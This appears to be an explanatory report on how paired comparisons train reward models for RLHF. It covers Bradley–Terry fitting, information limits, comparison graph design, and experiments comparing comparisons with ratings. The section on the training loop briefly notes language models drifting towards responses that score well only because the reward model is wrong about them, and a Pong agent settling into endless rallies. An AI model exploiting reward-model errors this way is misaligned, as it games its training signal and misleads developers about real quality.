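# Paired comparison queries for training reward models, and how the choice of question affects the number of answers needed

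## How answers to paired comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in an AI system's behaviour and returns a number, which is higher for behaviour people prefer. The behaviour could be a few seconds of a robot's movement (a trajectory, or a segment of one) or a language model's written response. Developers use reward models when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. For example, there is no formula for a well-scrambled egg or a kind reply, though most people can recognise one.

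People could rate each behaviour separately, for example with a score from 1 to 5. Most developers instead use paired comparison queries, in which a person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. In the 2026 course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps any ratings separate. Each answer to a query is a label. Labels take human time, and a reward model may need anything from tens to many thousands of them, so the choice of questions matters a good deal.

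Psychologists and food scientists used paired comparisons long before anyone trained a machine with them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern use to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher reward. The wider family of methods is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

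### The loop

An often-cited version comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It goes round like this:

1. The system acts and so produces a stock of behaviours.
2. The software draws two behaviours from the stock.
3. A person looks at both and picks one.
4. The software adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit all the answers so far.
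5. The system trains by trial and error, with the reward model's score as its reward, and its behaviour changes.
6. The new behaviours go into the stock, and the cycle starts again.

The fifth step reduces the amount of human feedback needed, because the reward model can score any number of behaviours that no person has looked at. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

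The sixth step matters because, as a system improves, it does things the early labels don't cover. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every label at the start, using a simulated labeller (a program that answers queries in place of a person). Their Pong-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. Fresh labels on the current system's behaviours, which researchers call on-policy behaviours, help prevent this.

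For language models, step 5 usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's distribution of responses moves away from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as the standard objective. Without the penalty, the language model may drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

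In a robot query, for example, a person watches two clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, each one to two seconds long. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to select the clip in which better things happen. For Hopper, the first priority is that the robot's centre moves to the right, and if the clips roughly tie on that, the one with the higher centre is better. The left and right arrow keys choose a clip, the up key records a tie and the down key means "can't tell". The software counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards "can't tell" answers.

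Liu and colleagues give an example for a language model, using a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response, which is more up to date, longer, and more cautious. Nobody can tell from the label alone which of these differences decided the choice.

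### From choices to scores

Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how choices depend on numbers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure things for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens. He noticed that observers contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice, and he used the contradictions as his measuring instrument. Each look at a specimen produces an impression. Impressions of the same specimen fluctuate from one occasion to the next, in a bell curve around a typical value $S$, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Fluctuations rarely reverse the order of two specimens that lie far apart, and they often reverse the order of two that lie close together, so the proportion of choices reveals the distance. In his simplest case,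 where all specimens fluctuate equally and independently,

$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the point on a standard bell curve where the proportion of the curve below it equals the proportion of readers who chose specimen 1. The factor 1.4142 is the square root of 2, which appears because the difference combines two separate fluctuations. If 73% choose specimen 1, then $x_{12}$ is about 0.613 and the specimens are 0.87 units apart. Thurstone also recognized that the fluctuations need not be independent. For example, a reader in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which tends not to change their order.

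Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula that reward models now use in 1952. (Ernst Zermelo seems to have got there first, in 1929, for chess.) In the version that Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, sets out, each item has a positive "worth" $\pi$, and the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is $A$'s share of their combined worth. Writing each worth as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives

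$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ depends only on the reward gap, $r_A-r_B$. The probability of choosing A is 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at a gap of 1, 88% at a gap of 2 and 95% at a gap of 3.

Bradley works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The fitted worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the model gives the third a 62% chance of beating the fourth because tasters had compared both with the first two. Reward models use the same kind of inference to score behaviours nobody has judged. The inference fails if the items fall into two groups and nobody has compared an item in one group with an item in the other.

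Thurstone's curve and the Bradley–Terry curve give very similar results in applications, according to Bradley, and the second is easier to extend. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several separate justifications for the model, including a proof that under plausible constraints it is the simplest by an explicit measure of simplicity. These justifications don't show that people's choices follow the model. Bradley found that it usually fitted his food and consumer data, and that when it didn't, one item often had a characteristic the others lacked. This gives less reassurance about AI behaviours, which can differ in many characteristics at once. Lambert objects more strongly that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can run in circles ($A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$, $C$ over $A$), in which case no single score represents them. *Asking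 Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, adds that the standard model doesn't account for which features a person is paying attention to.

People also disagree a lot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that when its researchers labelled some of the data themselves, picking the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time (random picks would agree 25% of the time). The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement when the gap in reward is small, but it puts the chance of a mistaken answer near zero when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%.

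### Fitting the reward model

Training needs a number for how badly the reward model predicted an answer. For one label, that number is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

or minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. Training adds this up over all the labels and changes the reward model to bring the total down.

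Suppose the reward model currently gives behaviour $A$ a reward of 2 and behaviour $B$ a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is 73%. If the person picks $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.31$. If the person picks $B$, it is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.31$. The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss, so an answer of $A$ widens the gap with strength 0.27 and an answer of $B$ narrows it with strength 0.73. If a hundred people compare the same pair and 73 choose $A$, the corrections cancel ($73 \times 0.27 = 27 \times 0.73$) and the gap stays at 1, where the predicted share matches the observed one. If all hundred chose $A$, the loss alone would keep widening the gap without limit, so in practice a penalty on large weights limits it.

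Adding 10 to both rewards makes them 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1, so the prediction is still 73% and the losses are still 0.31 and 1.31. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two reward models. Comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not their zero point, which is why Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero before training on them. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank behaviours, but its scores don't show whether the best one is any good. With language models, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the predictions. The labels therefore don't determine how the score of a poem should compare with the score of a tax answer.

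Doubling the rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted probability that people choose the higher-reward option from 73% to 88%. The labels therefore constrain the scale of the rewards, which measures how consistently people choose.

### Linear rewards and neural networks

In the taste test each product had its own score. A robot hardly ever moves the same way twice, so its reward has to come from features, meaning measurable aspects of a behaviour such as distance to a person. The simplest version is the linear reward, a sum of weights times features:

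$$r(\xi)=w_1\phi_1(\xi)+w_2\phi_2(\xi)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the behaviour, each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is how much the person cares about it.

Suppose a reward has two features, metres of progress and metres of clearance from a bystander, with weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. Behaviour $A$ advances 3 metres with 0.5 metres of clearance, so its reward is $3 + 1 = 4$. Behaviour $B$ advances 2 metres with 1.5 metres of clearance, so its reward is $2 + 3 = 5$. The gap between $A$ and $B$ is $-1$, and the chance that the person prefers $A$ is 27%. The gap depends on the behaviours only through the differences in their features. $A$ has one more metre of progress and one less metre of clearance, so the gap is $w_1 - w_2$ for any weights. Choosing $B$ is therefore evidence that clearance has a larger weight than progress. If both behaviours had the same clearance, the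 answer would give no information about the weight on clearance.

Liu and colleagues point out that fitting a linear reward to comparisons is logistic regression on feature differences, a standard statistical method. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, rather than a single best guess. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each setting by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. Settings that predicted the answer badly become less probable relative to the others.

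A linear reward requires someone to choose the features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calls the linear form very limiting, because it can't represent a reward that is nonlinear in the chosen features. A neural network removes the need to choose them. A small network, with two layers of 64 units, was enough for the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues. For language models, developers take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. This new layer is itself a linear reward. Its features are the numbers it receives from the rest of the network, 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3, and training changes these features along with the weights. The loss is the same as before, but maintaining an exact belief over the weights, which is feasible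 for a handful, is infeasible for millions.

### At most one bit

A choice between two behaviours gives at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives this limit as the reason a robot learns much less from a comparison than from an expert demonstration. If 1,000 reward functions are equally plausible, nine answers can't guarantee identifying the right one, because they have only 512 possible patterns. Ten answers could identify it if every answer were free of error and split the remaining candidates in half.

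Real answers fall short of the one-bit limit. If one behaviour is obviously better, the answer is predictable and provides almost no information. When one choice has a predicted probability of 73%, the answer can carry at most 0.84 bits. Some of that is noise, because even if the reward gap were already known to be exactly 1, the person's choice would still be uncertain, yet it would reveal nothing new about the reward. Pairs drawn at random will include many questions whose answers provide little information about the reward. Active selection tries to avoid these by calculating how much information an answer would provide before choosing the next pair.

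### Four costs

Researchers usually report sample efficiency, meaning how good a reward model or trained system becomes for a given number of labels. The number of labels is a convenient measure, but labels are only one of the resources used, and using fewer of them can require more of another resource.

Each comparison takes human time. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two video clips. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and very short clips saved little time because a person needs a while to work out what is going on. Comparing two long essays also yields only one label, but takes far longer.

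The effort of labelling also depends on how many behaviours a person has to read. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time to speed up collection. Ranking nine responses produces 36 comparisons, whereas comparing 36 separate pairs would mean reading 72 responses. The 36 comparisons are not independent, though, because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled the comparisons into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

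Calculating the best next pair also takes computing time, possibly while a person waits. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a method that uses some extra queries but spends less time generating each one. Training the system costs money too. Christiano and colleagues put one Atari run at about $25 of computing and 5,000 labels at about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, so even free labels would have cut their bill by only about 60%. Those proportions are from 2017 and apply to unskilled judgements of video games. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data today at around $500,000.

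Experiments with simulated labellers can measure labels and computation but not human effort, because a simulated labeller needs no wages and doesn't get bored. Several questions therefore need evidence. Does a reward model learn more from comparisons than from ratings when human effort is held equal, and not just the number of labels? Does calculating which pair to ask about improve on random choice by enough to justify the computation? When behaviours differ in several features at once, does using pairs built to differ in just one recover the right weights sooner? How many labels have been enough in practice, and do the savings found with simulated labellers also occur with human ones?

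## What one comparison is worth beside one rating, in theory

A rating appears to contain more information than a comparison. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, while a choice between two behaviours carries at most one bit. Two ratings also show which behaviour scored higher, but the two scores can't be recovered from a choice. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing data can never increase the information it holds about the thing it measures. Turning ratings into comparisons is a kind of processing, so comparisons seemingly could never be more informative than the ratings they replace.

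Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set out this objection and reject it. The inequality applies only if a person choosing between $A$ and $B$ privately scores each and reports which score was higher. If people compare in some other way, the comparison is a new measurement with its own errors, which may be smaller. For example, you can often see which of two circles is larger without much idea of what percentage of the page either covers. In their experiments with crowdworkers, direct comparisons usually contained fewer mistakes than comparisons derived from ratings.

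### Harsh and lenient raters

Some raters are harsh and some are lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) calls this severity, a systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. In the simplest model, a score is the reward plus the rater's personal offset plus random noise:

$$\text{score} = r + b_{\text{rater}} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose $A$ deserves 6 and $B$ deserves 5. A harsh rater with an offset of $-2$ gives $A$ a 4, and a lenient rater with an offset of $+1$ gives $B$ a 6. $B$ comes out ahead by 2, although $A$ is better by 1. If either rater had compared the two, the offset would have applied to both and cancelled, leaving a gap of $(6-2)-(5-2)=1$ for the harsh rater and $(6+1)-(5+1)=1$ for the lenient rater.

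Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, formalise this for language models. In their account, an annotator's choice depends on the true reward gap and on the difference between the annotator's biases about the two responses. A bias that is the same for both responses cancels out, but a bias towards one kind of response remains. For example, an annotator who likes long answers will favour the longer one whether they are rating or comparing.

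Ratings can be corrected for offsets, for instance by subtracting each rater's average score, but this needs many ratings from each rater and assumes that raters differ only by a constant. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that real miscalibration is often more complicated. They quote John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". Language models that act as raters have a similar problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated the severity of nine models on ten survey questions about hateful comments, and 30 of the 90 corrections specific to one model and one question were statistically significant. A single correction per model would miss these, but they would still cancel when a model compares two comments on the same question.

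Wang and Shah prove that a rater's scores can contain useful information beyond their order. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two items, and a coin toss decides who gets which. The lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.8 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. The better item wins by 0.6 if it goes to the lenient reviewer and loses by 0.4 if it goes to the strict one. The misleading gap is smaller than the correct one, and this is true of any two reviewers who each score better items higher, whenever one of the two allocations misleads. So a randomised rule that backs the higher score more often when the gap is larger will pick the better item more than half the time.

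The advantage can be small. In this example, one of the rules that Wang and Shah suggest would be right about 52% of the time, whereas either reviewer could have been right every time by comparing the two items. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to slower work such as peer review. They note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, scores may not agree with the same people's rankings, and rankings are often easier and faster to provide. Choosing between two video clips in a few seconds is more like those tasks than like peer review.

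### The same scaling in both formats

Comparisons cancel the offset, but each one returns only one bit. To weigh that advantage against that limitation, Shah and colleagues asked how accurately anyone could estimate the quality of $d$ items from $n$ labels in each format. They assumed that a rating equals the item's quality plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For comparisons they used Thurstone's model, in which the person chooses $A$ over $B$ if $A$'s quality minus $B$'s, plus bell-curve noise, is above zero. This noise has standard deviation $\sigma_o$ and applies to the difference between the two items, not to each item separately.

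Their measure of accuracy is the minimax risk. For any method of estimation, find the true qualities for which its expected squared error is worst. The minimax risk is the worst-case error of the method that does best on this test. With labels spread evenly over the items, or over all the pairs, and with $n$ large enough, the risk per item is

$$\text{ratings: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

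Here $\kappa$ depends on how far apart the items can be. If every item's quality is within $B$ of the average, two items can differ by at most $2B$, and $\kappa$ is the chance of a correct answer at that difference times the chance of a wrong one. $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, and it approaches 1/4 when even the most different items are hard to tell apart.

Squared error is proportional to $d/n$ in both formats, so twice as many labels halve it and twice as many items double it. Comparisons don't become less accurate relative to ratings as the list grows, even though 100 items form 4,950 pairs, because all 4,950 gaps follow from 99 of them. In a later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) extend the analysis to choosing the best of several items. This also changes only the constant in front of $d/n$, as long as the number of items shown at once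 stays small.

So the better format depends on the noise and the range of quality, but not on the size of the project. Shah and colleagues recommend first running a pilot, collecting a few labels of each kind on questions with known answers, and using the estimated noise to choose a format.

The constants in the theorem are too far apart to settle the choice between comparisons and ratings. Even with $\kappa$ at its most favourable value of 1/4, the lower limit for comparisons is $0.0002\,\sigma_o^2 d/n$ and the upper limit is $80\,\sigma_o^2 d/n$. The theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only if their noise is below about 0.11 times the rating noise, and that ratings do better only if it is above about 71 times. Any realistic pilot would find a ratio between these two values. The 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

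### The break-even point

For many items of nearly equal quality, and plenty of labels, one can work out the boundary by hand.

Start with the ratings. Each item receives $n/d$ of them, and averaging gives a squared error of $\sigma_c^2\,d/n$.

Each comparison involves two items, so each item takes part in $2n/d$ comparisons. Each item is compared with many others, and the errors in their estimated qualities average out. If people reported the difference as a number, the squared error would be $\sigma_o^2\,d/(2n)$, half the squared error of ratings with the same noise.

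But people only report which item is better. When two items are nearly equal, the share of people who choose $A$ rises by about 0.4 for each $\sigma_o$ of gap, which is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. A hundred comparisons of one pair determine that share to within about 5 percentage points, and so they determine the gap to within $0.05/0.4 = 0.125\,\sigma_o$. A hundred numerical differences would have determined it to within $0.1\,\sigma_o$. In squared terms the loss is a factor of $\pi/2$, or 1.57. Putting the two factors together,

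$$\text{squared error from comparisons} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} = 0.785\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

This equals the error from ratings when $\sigma_o = 2\sigma_c/\sqrt{\pi}$. For the same number of labels, comparisons give a smaller error if their noise $\sigma_o$ is below about 1.13 times the rating noise $\sigma_c$.

Now suppose the objection at the start was right and people compare two items by privately rating each one. A comparison then contains the noise of two ratings, so its noise variance is twice that of a single rating and $\sigma_o$ is 1.41 times $\sigma_c$. This is above 1.13, so ratings are more efficient, and 1,000 of them would be as good as 1,571 comparisons. That advantage is much smaller than the 6.7-to-1 ratio in bits, because most of the extra detail in a noisy rating is noise.

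This version of private rating leaves out offsets. Suppose each rating comes from a different person, so nobody can correct for severity. The spread of offsets then adds noise to the ratings but not to the comparisons. If the standard deviation of the offsets is more than about 0.76 times the noise in one private impression, comparisons are more informative than ratings, even though people make them by privately rating each item.

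Two other changes favour ratings. The calculation counts labels, but a person has to look at two behaviours to give one comparison. If looking takes nearly all the time, people can give only half as many comparisons as ratings in the same time, and the break-even falls from 1.13 to 0.80. (In practice, crowdworkers were usually faster at comparing.) The items may also differ a lot in quality. If the gap between two items is twice the comparison noise, people choose the better one 98% of the time, and an answer gives only about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as it would for a near tie. A numerical rating with constant noise doesn't become less precise as the gap grows.

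### Which pairs to compare

Ratings only need to be spread across all the items, but with comparisons it also matters which items are paired. The comparison graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. It has to be connected, meaning that there is a route along the lines from any item to any other. Otherwise each connected part has its own arbitrary zero point, and the labels give no information about how items in different parts compare.

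Some connected graphs also work better than others. Suppose there are 10 items and 90 comparisons. A chain compares item 1 with item 2, item 2 with item 3 and so on, 10 times each. A star compares one reference item with each of the other nine, also 10 times each. An all-pairs design compares each of the 45 pairs twice.

Statisticians analyse these designs as electrical circuits. They treat each comparison as a 1-ohm resistor, so 10 comparisons of the same pair are 10 resistors in parallel, with a combined resistance of 0.1 ohms. For items of nearly equal quality, the squared error of an estimated gap is proportional to the resistance between the two items. In the chain, items 1 and 10 are nine links apart, and the resistances of those links add up to 0.9 ohms. In the star, any two outer items are two links apart, so the resistance between them is 0.2 ohms. In the all-pairs design, many routes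 connect any two items, and the resistance between them is 0.1 ohms.

| Design | Pairs compared (10 items) | Comparisons per pair | Largest resistance (ohms) | Average squared error relative to all pairs, 10 items | The same, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 9 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Chain | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 34 |

Comparing everything with one fixed reference therefore needs about twice as many labels as comparing all pairs, however long the list is. It would need more if the reference were much better or worse than the other items, since most answers would then be predictable. The chain gets worse as it gets longer. Shah and colleagues prove that the minimax risk per item scales as $d/n$, the best possible rate, for both all-pairs and star designs, but somewhere between $d^2/n$ and $d^3/n$ for the chain. The chain's bounds also apply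 to two groups of items with every pair compared inside each group but only one pair compared across them. This could easily happen if two teams label separate batches and share a single pair.

Comparing every pair is impractical for long lists, since 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs. A sparse comparison graph can do about as well if it has no bottlenecks. If each item is compared with ten others, 1,000 items need only 5,000 distinct pairs.

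The circuit analogy also holds under more general assumptions. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves for the Bradley–Terry model that, with many comparisons per pair, relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error on any pair by the sum of two terms, one depending on the resistance between the two items and the other on how well connected the whole graph is. The result also covers randomly chosen pairs, even with very uneven sampling, as long as the least likely pair has enough chance of being chosen.

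Shah and colleagues also tested the theory with people. They recruited 140 crowdworkers for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. They assigned each worker at random to one of five comparison graphs. The all-pairs graph gave the best estimates overall and the chain gave the worst, as the theory predicts, although Shah and colleagues warn that real answers can depart from the model.

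### Responses compared only once

Reward model training for language models seems to break these rules. Developers typically generate two responses to a prompt, ask someone to compare them, and use neither response in another comparison. With $N$ responses, there are $N/2$ comparisons, and the comparison graph consists of $N/2$ disconnected pairs.

Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of competing chatbots. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. To estimate $N$ separate scores from random comparisons, the number of comparisons has to grow at least as fast as $N \log N$. Ignoring constant factors, that is around 92,000 comparisons for 10,000 responses, but developers would have 5,000.

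A reward model estimates one function of features that all the responses share, rather than a separate score for each response. For example, a linear reward for a robot might have one weight on progress and one on clearance from bystanders. If people compare a thousand pairs of clips and no clip is used twice, the pairs are disconnected, but every answer is still evidence about the same two weights. Once those weights are known, they give the reward of any clip.

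With features, the requirement that the graph be connected becomes a requirement that the pairs differ in enough ways to determine each weight. If one clip in each pair always had an extra metre of progress and one metre less clearance, a thousand answers would determine only the difference between the two weights. The requirement that the graph be connected is a special case. If each item has its own feature, which is 1 for that item and 0 for all others, the weights are the items' scores. The pairs then determine those scores, up to a shared constant, exactly when the graph is connected.

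Neural networks are harder to analyse because they can represent so many functions. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on Bradley–Terry comparisons still converges on the right preference probabilities as labels accumulate, even if every response appears only once. They assume that the features are known in advance, the true reward changes smoothly with them, training gets close to the best possible fit, and few pairs have a near-certain answer. The last assumption matters because the formula for the error in an estimated reward gap divides by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is roughly the probability that people choose the first response. This product is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair with a 95% favourite. They conclude that people should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

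The theorem gives only a weak guarantee of how quickly prediction error falls as labels are added. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and under the weakest assumption about lopsided pairs, its upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\beta/(\beta+k)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $k$ is the number of features and $\beta$ measures how smooth the reward is. With $\beta = 2$ and 10 features, halving the bound takes 64 times as many labels. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, it takes $2^{385}$ times as many, a 116-digit number. Developers get useful reward models from thousands of labels, so the theorem can't fully explain their success. Probably the rewards people use depend on only a few directions among the features, and pretraining, which needs no preference labels, has already made those directions easy to find.

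This theory doesn't require the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues paired responses to different prompts, using existing reward models as simulated labellers and 40,000 labels. The resulting reward models chose better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. However, the simulated labellers could score any response on a common scale, and a person choosing between a good poem and a correct tax answer may not have one.

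Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons omit some information about trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one version of a language model corrects a factual error on one prompt, and another version improves the style of an answer to a different prompt. People may prefer the improved response in both cases, but these choices don't show which improvement matters more. The Bradley–Terry model would infer the size of each improvement from how consistently people choose it, but people can consistently choose a response that is only trivially better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only such choices can reliably find the language model people would most prefer. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a response, and found that adding this information to training improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.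 On this argument, a developer who has to trade off improvements on different prompts needs some ratings, even where comparisons are less noisy.

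## Experiments that collect both comparisons and ratings

In theory, comparisons beat ratings when their noise is low enough. For nearly equal items, a comparison's noise must be less than about 1.13 times a rating's. Whether people's comparisons are that accurate has to be measured. Several experiments have collected both comparisons and ratings on the same material, some from people and some from language models acting as judges.

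### Crowdworkers

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers to one of two versions of the same questions. One version asked for a number for each item, such as the share of a box that a circle fills. The other showed the items in pairs and asked which had the larger number.

The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons so that they could score both versions in the same way. They checked whether each worker's ratings on consecutive questions put the items in the right order, counting a tie as half an error. Advertising taglines and image search results have no correct ranking, so for those two tasks "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

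| Task | Items | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 10 | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 8 | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
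| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had lower error than ratings on all seven tasks. With about 50 workers per version, the two-point gap for taglines could easily be chance, but the 29-point gap for distances could not. Workers who only said which pair of cities was farther apart were right 83% of the time, while those who estimated each distance as a number put the distances in order barely better than guessing would.

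Differences in how harshly workers rate can't explain these gaps, because both numbers in each derived comparison came from the same worker, so a constant offset would cancel. The extra errors must come from producing the numbers. Carelessness may explain some of them, since workers earned 20 cents however long they took, and coming up with 16 distances is tedious. Either way, if people compared items by privately rating both, they would have made as many mistakes as the raters did, but they made far fewer for circles, distances and piano notes.

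The times in the table are for a whole task, not for one answer. The rating version needed one answer per item, while the comparison version could have needed fewer, because each answer covers two items. Shah and colleagues don't state how many pairs they showed, but their later analysis implies a minimum for three tasks. They estimated a score for every item in the spelling, distance and piano tasks, which requires a connected comparison graph, and connecting 16 items takes at least 15 pairs. If every worker saw the same pairs, a comparison of distances took at most 5.6 seconds, against 19 seconds for a rating. The same reasoning gives at most 7.3 seconds against 13.4 for piano notes, and at most 21 seconds against 66 for spelling.

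The time saved per answer is uncertain for the other tasks. For example, if each circle appeared in only one pair, workers made about 12 comparisons at 8 seconds each, slightly slower than the 7 seconds they took per rating.

Fewer mistakes per answer don't guarantee better final estimates, because a comparison doesn't measure the size of the difference. So Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each version, estimated every item's score from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. They measured the squared error of the scores and the rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

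| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons were clearly better for distances. They were also better for piano notes, but the squared error varied so much between draws (a standard deviation of about 0.3) that the difference of 0.064 means little. For spelling, ratings had a squared error 0.008 lower, which is also well within the variation, but the median time was 3.6 times as long for ratings as for comparisons, so anyone paying by the minute should have preferred comparisons on all three tasks.

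One step in the analysis favoured comparisons. Before measuring the error, the researchers rescaled both sets of estimates so that the lowest item scored −1 and the highest scored 1. Comparisons alone can't supply that scale, so a publisher who wants to know how many words are misspelled, and not just which paragraph is worse, would need some ratings or counts.

This test wasn't possible for the other four tasks, because two had no correct answers, in the third each worker saw different circles, and in the fourth the pairs of photographs didn't form a connected graph.

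### Professional translators

Experts with a detailed scoring method gain less from comparing. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. They used three formats:

- The translator sees one translation, marks each error and grades it as major or minor. A fixed rule turns the marks into a score.
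- The translator marks errors in the same way but sees two translations side by side.
- The translator sees two translations and picks the better one on a five-point scale (much better, better or about the same), without marking errors.

The same three people judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between people can't explain differences between formats. Song and colleagues measured how much the three people agreed on which translation was better, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

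| Languages | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Plain comparison hardly improved agreement. Marking errors with both translations in view improved it more, especially for German, apparently because translators treated shared mistakes more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators treated it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. A translator working on one text at a time often flags a mistake in one text and overlooks it in the next, which adds noise to the difference between the two scores.

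The test was hard because the researchers had deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. They estimate that plain comparison costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but they found it less able to detect subtle differences. They suspect that choosing without marking errors is mentally demanding, since the translator has to weigh accuracy against style across two whole passages at once. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest passages.

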